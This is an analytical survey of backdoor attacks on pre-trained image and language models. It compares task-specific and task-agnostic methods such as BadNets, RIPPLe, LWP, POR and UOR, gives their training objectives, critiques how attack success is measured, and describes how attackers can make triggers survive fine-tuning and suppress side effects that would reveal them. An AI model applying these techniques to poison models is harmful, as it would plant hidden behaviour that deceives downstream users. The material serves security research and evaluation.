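# Task-agnostic and task-specific backdoors in pre-trained models

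## Backdoors, fine-tuning and how success is measured

In machine learning, a backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input carries a particular signal, called the trigger, which can be a word, a sentence form, a change to an image or a sound. The model works normally on all other inputs, so a user who tests it on ordinary data has no reason to suspect it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trace the first such attack on deep networks to 2017 in their survey *Backdoor Learning*. Interest has grown since then as more people build systems on models that somebody else trained and published.

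An attacker can build a task-specific backdoor for one known task, such as getting marked messages past a spam filter. An attacker can also plant a task-agnostic backdoor in a general-purpose model without knowing what others will use the model for, hoping it will work in many of their tasks at once. Whether this wider reach is easy to achieve, and whether it makes a backdoor harder to defend against, depends a good deal on how researchers measure success, and they measure it in different ways.

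### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a network on about 8,600 pictures of American traffic signs to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. They added copies of some stop-sign pictures to the training set, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign and the label changed to "speed limit". The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures, so a customer who checked it on held-out clean pictures would have accepted it. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

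One can picture the backdoor as a second network that runs beside the honest one, looks only for the trigger and overrules the honest answer when it finds it. The attacker cannot add a second network, because the user would notice the changed architecture, so training has to fold the trigger detector into the ordinary weights. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the attacker's objective as a sum of two parts. The attacker looks for weights θ that minimise

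Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over clean examples + Σ L(f(x*; θ), y*) over triggered examples.

Here f is the model, L is a penalty for a wrong output, y is the correct label, x* is an input with the trigger added, and y* is the label the attacker wants. The sum over clean inputs keeps accuracy high, and the sum over triggered inputs creates the backdoor. Large networks usually have enough capacity to learn both. But y* must be a label from a particular task, so an attacker who does not know the task cannot specify it.

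### From a published model to a user's classifier

Most users start from a model that a company or laboratory has pre-trained on general data, such as encyclopedia text or a large photograph collection. This model, f, turns an input x into a representation f(x), a long list of numbers that describes the input. The user downloads f and adds a final layer g, with random initial weights, to convert the representation into a label for the user's own task (the downstream task). The user then fine-tunes the model by training both f and g on labelled examples from that task. The finished classifier computes y = g(f(x)).

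Much of the task-agnostic literature relies on an argument that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) made in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. Once g is fixed, the input affects the prediction only through f(x). If the attacker has trained f to map every input with the trigger to the same vector v, then every such input gets the label g(v), whatever else it contains. The attacker needs no label for this, because a target vector replaces y* in the objective. However, nobody can tell in advance which label g(v) will be, since g does not exist yet.

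Fine-tuning changes f as well, so the link between trigger and vector might not survive it. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, and that when a trigger hardly ever occurs in the user's data, training has almost no examples that would break the link. *BadPre* (2021) similarly points out that the user has no triggered examples with which to check the model's behaviour. Survival also depends on how much of the network the user retrains. Gu and colleagues moved their sign detector to Swedish signs by retraining only its last layers. Users of language models normally retrain the whole network, as Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, so a backdoor's survival in the sign detector is weak evidence that one would survive in a fine-tuned language model.

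### What the attacker knows and what the attacker controls

Task-specific and task-agnostic backdoors differ in what the attacker knows. This is easy to confuse with a difference in what the attacker controls, so the table below lists knowledge and control separately.

| Situation | Knowledge of the downstream task | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific, finished classifier | The task, its labels and usually its data | All of the training, final layer included |
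| Task-specific, pre-trained model | The task and a label, with the real data or a substitute | The published weights, but neither the user's final layer nor the fine-tuning |
| Task-agnostic, pre-trained model | None | The published weights, but neither the user's final layer nor the fine-tuning |

*Patronus* (2025) assumes a strict version of the attacker in the last row. This attacker has full control over pre-training, including the text, the architecture and the training procedure, but no access to the user's data, fine-tuning configuration or running system. In the survey by Li and colleagues, someone who supplies a whole model controls more than someone who supplies only a dataset or a training service. Yet that supplier may know the least about where the model ends up.

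An attack that distributes a pre-trained model can still be task-specific. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) assumes an adversary who distributes such a model but knows the training distribution and targets one fixed class. The survey by Cheng and colleagues uses a looser definition of "task-agnostic", which includes attacks where the attacker trains on a substitute dataset and then tests the backdoor on other datasets, sometimes from another domain. If the distinction depends on what the attacker knows about the task, these are better described as task-specific backdoors with some transfer to other datasets, because the training objective included a label from the start.

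### Degrees of task-agnosticism

Attacks that need no knowledge of the task differ widely in what they achieve. The least demanding only cause errors, and the attacker cannot choose what the wrong output will be. Gu and colleagues call an attack untargeted if any wrong output counts as success. BadPre does this for text, and FAB, the speech attack in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), does it for audio. FAB's trigger lowered performance on every downstream task tested, in some cases to roughly random guessing.

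More ambitious attacks send every input containing a given trigger to the same label, which the attacker discovers only after the user has fine-tuned the model. The attacks of Zhang and colleagues and of Shen, Ji and colleagues both plant several triggers, each with its own target vector, in the hope that the fine-tuned model will map different vectors to different labels. If it does, the attacker can pick the trigger that gives the wanted label.

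The most demanding aim is to make the model predict a label the attacker chose beforehand. Shen, Ji and colleagues describe an earlier attack on image models, the latent backdoor, which ties the trigger to the representation that clean pictures of a target class produce. This gives the attacker some control over the outcome, but it works only if the downstream task contains that class. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets a strict standard, counting an attack as successful only if the model predicts the label the attacker forecast. That work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that has not been tampered with, but its standard applies equally to backdoors.

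When a task has only two labels, any error produces the one remaining label, so a single input can't show whether an attacker can choose the model's output or only make it wrong. Many of the text experiments use two-label tasks such as sentiment or spam classification, and a high success rate on these is poor evidence that the attacker could control the output on a task with ten labels.

### Three kinds of reach

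Writers on backdoors use the word "universal" for at least three properties, and an attack can have one without the others.

A task-agnostic backdoor is one that works across different tasks. If one user fine-tunes a poisoned model for spam detection and another fine-tunes it for sorting news, both of the resulting models misbehave.

A backdoor has reach across variants of the trigger if it still fires when the trigger looks or sounds somewhat different from the version used in training. Gu and colleagues trained theirs on digitally pasted squares, and it also fired on a photograph of a real Post-it note, though one photograph is weak evidence. *DSBA* (2026), an attack on image encoders, explicitly aims for a backdoor that keeps working after common changes such as cropping and colour adjustment. A task-specific backdoor can work across many variants of its trigger and still be useless outside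 its task.

The third measure is reach, which covers both different models and different ways of fine-tuning. In *UOR*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) score attacks on three language models (BERT, BART and XLNet) and three ways of adapting a model, two of which train a short learned prompt. A backdoor is stored in one model's weights and does not spread to another, so reach across models means that the attacker's method works on each model when the backdoor is planted afresh. Reach across ways of fine-tuning is about whether a single poisoned model stays dangerous when users adapt it differently. This is close to durability, the degree to which a backdoor survives the user's training.

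### Success rate, coverage and a worked example

Almost every experiment measures attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, and an attacker wants both to be high. ASR is the share of triggered inputs that produce the output the experimenter counts as the target. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

These measures are not enough for a task-agnostic backdoor. For example, a user might fine-tune a poisoned model to sort news articles into politics, business, science and sport. The test set holds 300 articles of each kind. The attacker planted three triggers, and the experimenter adds each in turn to the 900 articles that are not about sport.

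| Trigger | Label it produces | Articles moved to that label, out of 900 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sport | 891 | 99% |
| B | Sport | 882 | 98% |
| C | Sport | 873 | 97% |

The average ASR of 98% overstates the attacker's control, because the triggers can only make the model label articles as sport. No trigger makes an article pass as business, and articles that really are about sport keep their label. Label coverage, the share of labels that at least one trigger can reliably produce, is only one in four (25%).

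Du and colleagues introduced two scores to expose this. The first averages the ASR over triggers. The second takes the best ASR achieved on each label, counts zero for labels that no trigger reaches, and averages over labels. In the example, the first score is 98% and the second is about 25%. Du and colleagues found the same problem when they tested three triggers from POR, the method of Shen, Ji and colleagues, on a two-label toxicity task. One version scored 100% by trigger but 50% by label, because all three triggers led to the same label. Du and colleagues designed their own method, UOR, to spread triggers more evenly over the labels.

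An attack with n triggers can cover at most n labels. Du and colleagues count a label as covered only if the ASR is at least 90%, whereas Shen, Ji and colleagues count every label to which some trigger maps. Coverage percentages from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Durability is harder to measure for task-agnostic backdoors than for task-specific ones. For a task-specific backdoor, researchers can compare the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the user's fine-tuning. A task-agnostic backdoor has no target label until fine-tuning is over, so there is no earlier ASR to compare against. Researchers can instead report the ASR after fine-tuning, or check how close the representations of triggered inputs still are to the vector the attacker intended.

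### Why the raw success rate misleads

A first source of error is the choice of inputs. In the news example, suppose the experimenter adds the trigger to all 1,200 articles. A model with no backdoor that correctly labels all 300 sport articles and mislabels 18 of the others as sport will have an "ASR" of 318 in 1,200, or 26.5%. Counting only the 900 articles with other labels gives 2%. Zhang and colleagues leave out inputs that already have the target label, and so does *BITE* (2022), a study of backdoors in text.

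Results also depend on the random seed used in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with five seeds and found that the label a trigger produced changed from seed to seed. For each label, they report the best ASR across the seeds. In most runs, a trigger reached close to 100% on the label it produced, so reporting the best result probably overstates how many labels an attacker can target more than how reliably each trigger works. Still, the headline figures reflect favourable runs, and an attacker may achieve less against a given user's model.

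A single trigger word may have no effect in a long review, while several may overwhelm a short message, so an experimenter can push the attack success rate (ASR) towards 0% or 100% by choosing how many to insert. Shen, Ji and colleagues therefore measured the smallest number of insertions that flips the prediction. For one set of nine triggers, the average was 2.40 in Amazon reviews and 1.88 in tweets.

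The most serious mistake in measuring a backdoor's success is to omit the baseline, which is a clean model tested on the same triggered inputs. Adding a trigger changes the input, and that change alone can cause a clean model to make errors. The yellow square lowered the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' clean network from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoor's own effect was far larger, since a network they had trained to give random wrong answers when the square was present scored 1.3%. The gap between clean and backdoored models is not always so large. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained a clean and a poisoned model for each of several published attacks and tested both on the same triggered inputs. The results below are for BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

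| Trigger | "ASR" of the clean model | ASR of the poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points |
| Sentence structure | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points |
| Poetic style | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 points |

Rewriting sentences as poetry flipped most predictions even in a model with no backdoor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues give two reasons. Some rewritten sentences differ so much from the training data that the model misclassifies them. In others, the rewriting changed the meaning, so the new label was correct. They propose measuring a backdoor's real strength as the difference between the flip rates of models with and without it.

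The difference is a better measure than the raw ASR, but the clean model's failure rate limits how large it can be. When the clean model fails on 79.5% of the inputs, a backdoor can add at most 20.5 points, and the poetic trigger added about two thirds of that. Reporting both models' rates avoids the problem. The attacks in this comparison were all task-specific, but task-agnostic attacks need the same baseline. A clean BERT that Du and colleagues fine-tuned on a hate-speech dataset scored 76% on their trigger-averaged measure and 39%, about half as much, on the label-averaged one. This suggests that nearly all of these apparent successes fell on one label and were the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

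### Two senses of stealth

"Stealthy" can describe a trigger that people or filters overlook in an input, or an altered model that its user cannot tell from a clean one. BITE measures these separately, using clean accuracy for the model's stealth and other scores for how natural the poisoned text reads and how suspicious it looks among clean examples.

Shen, Ji and colleagues measure how noticeable a text trigger is by the share of the text's characters it takes up once it occurs often enough to work. The nine triggers mentioned above took up 7.5% of an average Amazon review and 17.3% of a tweet. The same trigger can thus be hard to notice in one downstream task and obvious in another, which is a problem for an attacker who does not know the task. Du and colleagues concede that the rare words they searched for made their attack stronger but also easier to notice. Triggers based on style or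 sentence structure are less noticeable, but their success rates fall the most when measured against a clean baseline.

Clean accuracy is a weak test of how well a model hides a backdoor, because it shows only that ordinary testing would not reveal it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* sets a much stricter test. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give a tester a clean model or a backdoored one, and the tester guesses which it is. The tester can inspect every weight and knows how the attack works in general, but does not know the trigger, the target class or the random choices made in planting the backdoor. The closer the tester's guesses are to chance, the better hidden the backdoor. A model can pass the accuracy test and fail this one badly. A stealthy trigger also does not imply a stealthy model, or vice versa. For example, the yellow square was plainly visible on the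 sign, but the network that responded to it looked normal in testing.

### Trigger optimisation and adversarial training

In trigger optimisation, the attacker searches for a good trigger using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output, instead of picking a trigger by hand. The search changes the trigger but not the model's weights. UOR includes such a search.

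Adversarial training changes a model's weights by finding inputs on which the model fails, often with the same gradients used to optimise triggers, and training the model on them. It is best known as a way to make ordinary models more robust, and it needs no trigger or attacker. An attacker can still use it when planting a backdoor, but optimising a trigger does not require it. Papers do not always distinguish adversarial training from trigger optimisation or planting a backdoor. Du and colleagues, for example, found that some poisoned models were slightly more accurate on clean data than the originals, and suggested that planting triggers may itself act to some extent like adversarial training. They did not test this explanation for the accuracy gain.

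## Backdoors made for one task and carried to others

An attacker who knows the downstream task can tie a trigger directly to one of its labels. But people fine-tune published models for many purposes, and the attacker may have guessed the wrong one. If a backdoor built for film reviews kept working in a spam filter, an attacker would hardly need a task-agnostic design. The evidence on whether backdoors carry over in this way is contradictory, probably in part because of how researchers score a backdoor on a task it wasn't built for.

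### A rare word tied to a label

The simplest attack on text is BadNets with a rare word as the trigger instead of the yellow square. The attacker inserts the word into some film reviews, relabels them "positive", and trains a classifier on the mixture. The attacker then removes the final layer and publishes the rest as a pre-trained model. The attacker chooses a rare word so that it seldom triggers the backdoor by accident and seldom appears in the user's data.

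The published model no longer has the final layer that produced the label "positive", but the rest of the network still places reviews with the trigger on the positive side of that layer's boundary. If a user fine-tunes the model to judge film reviews, the new task requires a similar boundary, so the trigger will probably produce "positive" again. A spam filter requires a different boundary, and the attacker's training does not determine which side of it triggered messages will fall on.

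### What fine-tuning does to the link

Even when the user's task is the one the attacker expected, fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) addressed this in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* with a method called RIPPLe. Let L_P be the model's penalty on triggered inputs, which the attacker wants to keep low, and L_FT the penalty on the user's clean data. If the user takes one small training step of size η to reduce L_FT, then L_P changes by approximately

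−η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT).

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The inner product of the two gradients is positive if they point in broadly the same direction, in which case the step that helps the user also strengthens the backdoor, and negative if they point in opposing directions, in which case the user's training weakens it. RIPPLe penalises negative products while the attacker is planting the backdoor, which steers the model towards weights where the user's training will damage the backdoor less.

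The full version of the method, RIPPLES, also modifies the trigger's word embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. Fine-tuning adjusts a word's embedding mainly when the word occurs in the training data, so a rare word's embedding should barely change.

To use the inner product, the attacker has to estimate ∇L_FT from some dataset, so the protection applies to that dataset's task or one much like it. Training a spam filter produces different gradients, and the formula gives no reason to expect the backdoor to survive them.

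*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach, called LWP. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and fine-tuning tends to change the upper layers most. An attacker who trains only on the final label may leave much of the link between trigger and label in those upper layers. LWP also plants the link in the shallow layers, those nearest the input, and uses a combination of rare words as its trigger. The method was meant to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning, but it could plausibly also help the backdoor carry over to other tasks. If the shallow layers already give triggered text a distinctive representation, the layers above will receive that representation whatever the task.

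### Two tests of migration

Du and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their paper on UOR, their task-agnostic attack. They planted task-specific backdoors in BERT using film-review sentences from SST-2, fine-tuned the poisoned models on other datasets, and measured how often the trigger produced the target label, 0. On SST-2 itself, the BadNets, RIPPLES and LWP attacks all reached an ASR of 100%. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning on four other two-label datasets.

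| Dataset used for fine-tuning | Clean model | BadNets | RIPPLES | LWP | UOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 6.5% | 27.2% | 40.1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Enron (email spam) | 1.8% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Lingspam (email spam) | 1.0% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Twitter (toxic messages) | 7.9% | 14.0% | 17.3% | 95.2% | 100% |

The clean-model figures come from the paper's main experiment and are averages over three triggers, so they are only a rough baseline, but they are enough to show that BadNets had little effect on the Twitter data. The table omits a fifth dataset, HateSpeech, because a clean model already scored 76% on it.

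Over the four datasets, RIPPLES averages 32%, BadNets 29% and LWP 98%. RIPPLES's extra protection against fine-tuning therefore added very little over BadNets once the task changed, as expected, since it estimates the user's gradients on a single task.

Du and colleagues conclude that LWP transfers less well than UOR, but their results hardly support a general ranking. Most of the gap between the two methods' overall averages comes from HateSpeech, where LWP scored 79%. Without HateSpeech and SST-2, UOR averages 99.2%, and the version of UOR that searches for its triggers averages 97.8%, slightly below LWP's 98.0%. The scoring also favored UOR, because it had three triggers and the comparison used the best of those that led to label 0, while each rival had one trigger or one fixed combination.

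The choice of label 0 as the target also mattered. In the main experiment, UOR without trigger search averaged 50% across the two labels on the Twitter data. Since it scored 100% on label 0, it must have scored about zero on label 1. If the same comparison had targeted label 1, UOR would have appeared to fail completely on this dataset.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024) later got a very different result for LWP. In *SynGhost*, they compared older attacks with their own, which uses sentence structure as its trigger. They planted the older backdoors with IMDB reviews instead of SST-2 sentences.

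| Dataset used for fine-tuning | Labels | Clean model | RIPPLES | LWP | SynGhost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 2 | 42.2% | 7.7% | 100% | 87.9% |
| Lingspam (email spam) | 2 | 4.2% | 0.7% | 47.2% | 100% |
| OffensEval (offensive messages) | 2 | 25.0% | 19.8% | 21.6% | 91.7% |
| Yelp (star ratings) | 5 | 34.0% | 10.6% | 1.1% | 99.2% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 4 | 12.9% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 99.7% |

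LWP still worked on film reviews, but it fell from 100% to 47% on Lingspam, the only other dataset that appears in both tables. On AGNews it scored below the clean model. LWP also reached 91% and 98% on two sentence-pair tasks, but clean models scored 73% and 69% there, so those scores are much weaker evidence that the backdoor worked than they seem.

### Why the tests might disagree

The number of labels could explain part of the difference. All the datasets in the UOR test had two labels, whereas AGNews has four and Yelp has five. If a trigger still pushes every input to one label, but not the label the experimenter counts, its ASR will be close to zero, and this mismatch is more likely when there are more labels. The number of labels cannot be the whole explanation, because LWP also did badly on OffensEval, which has two.

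The models also learned their triggers in source texts of very different lengths, since SST-2 consists of single sentences and IMDB of long reviews. Length alone does not defeat LWP, which scored 98% on IMDB and 100% on Lingspam in the UOR test. Cheng, Du and colleagues argue that inserted words are ineffective in long texts, which may be true of some attacks.

The two tests also disagree about other attacks, although both papers used the same software toolkit. SOS, an attack whose trigger is a whole sentence, reached only 6% on SST-2 in the UOR test, even though SST-2 was the dataset used to plant it. In the SynGhost test, it reached 99.8% on SST-2 after being planted on IMDB. After fine-tuning on SST-2, the clean accuracy of a model backdoored with LWP was about 2 points below a clean model's in the UOR test and almost 9 points below in the SynGhost test. Differences this large suggest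 that the results depend heavily on how the experimenters set up each rival attack.

Each team was presenting a new attack that it wanted to compare well with older ones, so neither was a neutral judge. The tests are also not independent, because Wei Du and Gongshen Liu co-wrote both papers. In both papers' tests, RIPPLES carried over poorly, while LWP carried over well between sets of film reviews. These results leave open whether LWP carries over to unrelated tasks.

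### What gets lost between tasks

Several things change when a backdoored model is transferred to a new task, so a low attack success rate (ASR) does not show which change weakened the backdoor.

A user who adapts a backdoored model to a new task replaces its final layer, which removes the attacker's target label. If the new task has the same labels, training can recreate the old decision boundary. But if the backdoor was built to make film reviews come out as "positive" and the new task is classifying news by topic, no new label naturally corresponds to the target. The trigger may still strongly affect the output, but produce a label that nobody predicted.

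New labels cannot explain every failure. SST-2 and IMDB both ask whether a film review is positive or negative, yet BadNets' success rate still dropped from 100% to 27% between them. One possible reason is the gap between domains, which includes differences in vocabulary, style and length. A word that dominates a single sentence may have little effect among several hundred others. Cheng, Du and colleagues report that attacks of this family generally weaken as the gap widens.

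Forgetting during fine-tuning may also explain why a backdoor fails to carry over. Fine-tuning changes the weights that connect the trigger to its effect, even if it leaves the trigger itself unchanged. The EP attack, for example, alters only the embedding of the trigger word, which should hardly change during fine-tuning because the word is rare. In the test by Du and colleagues, EP's success rate still fell from 100% on SST-2 to 62% on IMDB and to 1.5% on Enron, which is about the level of a clean model. The altered embedding was presumably still there, but the layers above it no longer turned it into the target label.

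Du and colleagues report means over five runs, so an ASR of 27% could mean that the trigger changed the predicted label of about a quarter of the reviews in every run, which would suggest a weakened link. It could also mean that the trigger worked almost perfectly in one run and hardly at all in the other four, which would suggest a strong link that usually led to the wrong label.

A backdoor can also overfit, meaning it depends on peculiarities of the dataset used to plant it. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, built a platform for comparing eight backdoor attacks and fourteen defences on image classifiers. They found that attacks with a lower attack success rate (ASR) tended to transfer better. Overfitting would explain this, because an attacker who pushes the ASR as high as possible on one dataset may rely on features that other datasets lack.

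It is unclear whether the pattern holds for text. BadNets, RIPPLES, EP and LWP all scored 100% on SST-2 in the UOR test and then diverged widely, so their original success rates could not have predicted which would transfer. Pang and colleagues also distinguish between users who retrain the whole model and users who train only the new classifier. Training only the classifier leaves the attacker's weights unchanged, so forgetting cannot occur and the effect of the new labels is easier to isolate.

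### Unintended effects on unrelated tasks

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *The Ripple Effect*, whose title is unrelated to RIPPLe. They asked whether the trigger changed the model's output at all, rather than whether it still produced the attacker's label.

The researchers planted backdoors in BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5, using either IMDB film reviews or AGNews topics. The triggers were ordinary words, including a politician's name, because a real attacker might want to influence how a model handles texts about a particular person or brand. The backdoors worked almost perfectly on their original tasks. They then replaced each model's final layer and trained only the new layer on a different task, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or sorting DBPedia encyclopedia entries into 14 classes.

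To measure the side effects, they compared how the finished classifier distributed triggered and clean texts over the labels. Let P(c) be the share of triggered texts that the classifier puts in class c, and Q(c) the share of clean texts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

D = Σ P(c) ln(P(c) / Q(c)),

summed over all classes. It is zero if the trigger leaves the distribution unchanged. If every triggered text lands in a class that normally receives a share q, the divergence is ln(1/q). That comes to 0.69 for a task with two equally common labels and 2.64 for one with fourteen, so a value of 0.6 can mean an almost complete takeover in one task and a moderate shift in another.

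One backdoor in BERT, trained to get film reviews labelled "negative", also greatly changed how a classifier labelled DBPedia texts. The classifier labelled 6.1% of clean texts as animals, but 99.88% of texts containing the trigger, a divergence of 2.79. The next table shows the DBPedia results for backdoors planted with news topics.

| News topic the attacker targeted | DBPedia class that received most triggered texts | Share of clean texts | Share of triggered texts |
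|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Company | 10.8% | 100% |
| Sports | Athlete | 8.0% | 99.99% |
| World | Office holder | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| Science and technology | Animal | 17.0% | 98.9% |

Business and sports led to classes with related meanings. Zhang, Shen and colleagues see no such relation in the other two cases and conclude that similarity of meaning is not the root cause. World news and office holders arguably have something in common, but it is hard to see what technology and animals share. Similarity may influence which class receives the triggered texts without being necessary for the effect.

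A more general explanation is that planting the backdoor gives triggered texts a distinct representation. In two-dimensional plots of the representations, triggered and clean texts formed clearly separate clusters. A new final layer is then likely to put most triggered texts in one class. This also happens in a task-agnostic attack, but here the attacker did not intend it.

The BERT backdoor's ASR would have been nearly 100% if only "animal" had been counted as the target, and almost zero if any other class had been chosen instead. A low ASR on a new task, including in the migration tests, is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

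### How far the side effects extend

The strength of the effect varied. In BART, one trigger trained towards "positive" barely changed the DBPedia results (a divergence of 0.07), but the same trigger trained towards "negative" made the model classify 93% of texts as "written work" (a divergence of 2.39). In OPT-1.3B, a larger language model, the trigger raised the share of tweets assigned to one of two classes on a disaster-detection task from 50% to 98.8%, but hardly changed the output on medical texts.

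Zhang, Shen and colleagues also found side effects outside this kind of attack. When they trained a backdoor to cause arbitrary errors instead of one chosen label, the trigger still raised the share of film reviews assigned to one class from 51.8% to 99.3%. In an image classifier moved from photographs of objects to pictures of house numbers, the share of images in the most affected class rose from 4.2% to 42.9%.

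The frozen weights probably make the side effects look stronger than they would be for many users, because retraining the whole model may weaken the backdoor, as happened to BadNets in the UOR test. Freezing the weights also produced a rather poor classifier in some cases. The DBPedia test set has equal numbers of texts in each class, so an accurate model would put about 7% in each, but the BERT model with the "animal" backdoor put 17% of clean texts under "album" and 1.4% under "written work". Poor accuracy is not the only cause of the side effects, since BART spread clean texts almost evenly across the classes and still showed strong side effects for some backdoors.

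A backdoor's side effects on other tasks can extend the attacker's reach, but they can also expose the backdoor. If the trigger is a politician's name, a user may notice that a topic classifier labels every article about that person as sport. A rare trigger word would cause the same distortion, but few users would see it.

### Suppressing the side effects

Zhang, Shen and colleagues also tested a way for an attacker to reduce the side effects, which would make the backdoor harder to notice. The attacker trains the model on several other tasks together with the backdoor task, so that it learns to respond to the trigger only in the intended task. The attacker does not need to know what the user's task will be.

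The researchers planted backdoors using film reviews and tested them on ten tasks not used in training. Many of the divergences were above 0.5 without the mitigation, and most were below 0.1 with it. For product descriptions in BERT, the divergence fell from 0.96 to 0.001. The ASR on film reviews stayed above 99%. These results are also a partial control for the earlier experiments. Adding a politician's name to a text might change any model's output, but the same name had little effect on most of the models with the mitigation, so the word itself cannot account for most of the shift.

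The mitigation was less reliable for backdoors planted with news topics. In one T5 model, the divergence on disaster tweets fell only from 1.72 to 1.16, and in a few other cases it rose.

It is also uncertain how well the intended backdoor works on a closely related dataset. The researchers fine-tuned models with the mitigation on BBC news classification, a task very similar to AGNews, and found an ASR of 95% for one combination of model and label but 31% for another. Their ASR includes inputs that already belong to the target class, so an accurate clean model would score about 25% with four equally common classes. An ASR of 31% therefore means the backdoor had almost no effect.

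Removing the backdoor before fine-tuning also reduced the side effects. A published removal method lowered the divergence on IMDB from 0.60 to 0.003, but the model's accuracy on AGNews fell from 92% to 27%, barely better than guessing among four topics. The model may have stopped responding to the trigger because it had lost most of its ability to tell texts apart.

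## NeuBA, POR and UOR, which tie triggers to fixed representations

When a backdoor built for one task spills over into another, the trigger gives texts a distinct representation, and the new final layer then puts most of them in one class. Three attacks on language models cause this effect deliberately. NeuBA ("neuron-level backdoor attack") comes from *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, by Zhang and colleagues. Shen, Ji and colleagues designed POR ("predefined output representation"), and Du and colleagues UOR ("uniform and universal output representations"). In all three, the attacker has no target label and instead ties each trigger to a vector. The user's final layer later maps that vector to a label, and the user doesn't know the vector exists.

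### A vector in place of a label

Let f₀ be the clean pre-trained model and f the poisoned copy. The attacker has n triggers t₁, …, tₙ and a target vector for each, v₁, …, vₙ. Writing x ⊕ tᵢ for a text x with trigger tᵢ inserted, the attacker trains f to minimise

Σᵢ Σₓ ‖f(x ⊕ tᵢ) − vᵢ‖² + λ Σₓ ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖².

The first sum is small when every text containing tᵢ gets a representation close to vᵢ. The second is small when clean texts keep the representations they had before the attack, and λ sets the balance between the two. Neither sum uses labels, so the attacker can compute both from unlabelled text.

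Besides preserving accuracy, the second sum keeps a model with a single trigger from satisfying the first sum by giving every text the same vector, triggered or not. Shen, Ji and colleagues warn of this and use a frozen copy of the original model as the reference f₀. BERT produces a vector for each piece of a text and one for a special classification token, and most classifiers use the classification token's vector. When POR targets a classifier, it changes only that vector and keeps all the others close to those of the frozen copy, even in triggered texts.

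NeuBA has the same first part, but to protect clean behaviour, the attacker keeps training the model on its original pre-training task, such as guessing hidden words, alongside the backdoor. Du and colleagues point out that this approach is less general because pre-training tasks vary from model to model, and they could not apply NeuBA to BART or XLNet. For UOR, they instead compare the model's representations of clean texts with those of a frozen model, as in POR.

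### Choosing the vectors by hand

To reach several labels, an attacker needs vectors that a future final layer is likely to classify differently. NeuBA uses vectors at right angles to one another. POR has two schemes, both using vectors in which each entry is −1 or +1.

In POR-1, the attacker divides the vector into n equal blocks. The first vector is −1 everywhere, and each later one switches one more block to +1 until all are +1, which gives n + 1 vectors. In POR-2, the attacker divides the vector into m blocks and uses every combination of −1 and +1 blocks, which gives 2ᵐ vectors, or eight for three blocks.

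Neighbouring vectors in POR-1 can be very similar. With eight blocks, two neighbours match on seven, so their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is 6/8, or 0.75. In POR-2 with three blocks, the closest pairs have a similarity of only 1/3. A final layer will therefore more easily give the same label to neighbours in POR-1 than in POR-2.

### A worked example with two labels

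Suppose each representation is just two numbers, and three users each build a spam filter from the same poisoned model. Each filter's linear final layer computes a score s = w · v + b from the representation v and labels the message "spam" if s is positive. The attacker has planted triggers A, B and C with the vectors shown below.

| Trigger and vector | First user: w = (2, 1), b = 0 | Second user: w = (−2, 1), b = 0 | Third user: w = (1, 0.5), b = 2 |
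|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 1) | 3, spam | −1, not spam | 3.5, spam |
| B: (1, −1) | 1, spam | −3, not spam | 2.5, spam |
| C: (−1, −1) | −3, not spam | 1, spam | 0.5, spam |

An attacker who wants spam to pass as ordinary mail needs trigger C against the first user and A or B against the second. No trigger works against the third. The attacker fixed the vectors before any of these final layers existed, so they must try each trigger on a finished filter to find out what it does.

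A and C have opposite vectors, which is the idea behind POR's choice of signs. Shen, Ji and colleagues reason that if a vector V produces the output WV + B, the attacker would like a second vector that produces the opposite output, −WV − B. The attacker controls only the vector, so they treat −V, which gives −WV + B, as the best available choice. This makes it more likely that the two triggers lead to different labels, but doesn't guarantee it. In the two-label example, the scores of v and −v are b + w · v and b − w · v, which have opposite signs only if |w · v| is larger than |b|. For the third user, w · v is 1.5 and b is 2, so both triggers lead to "spam".

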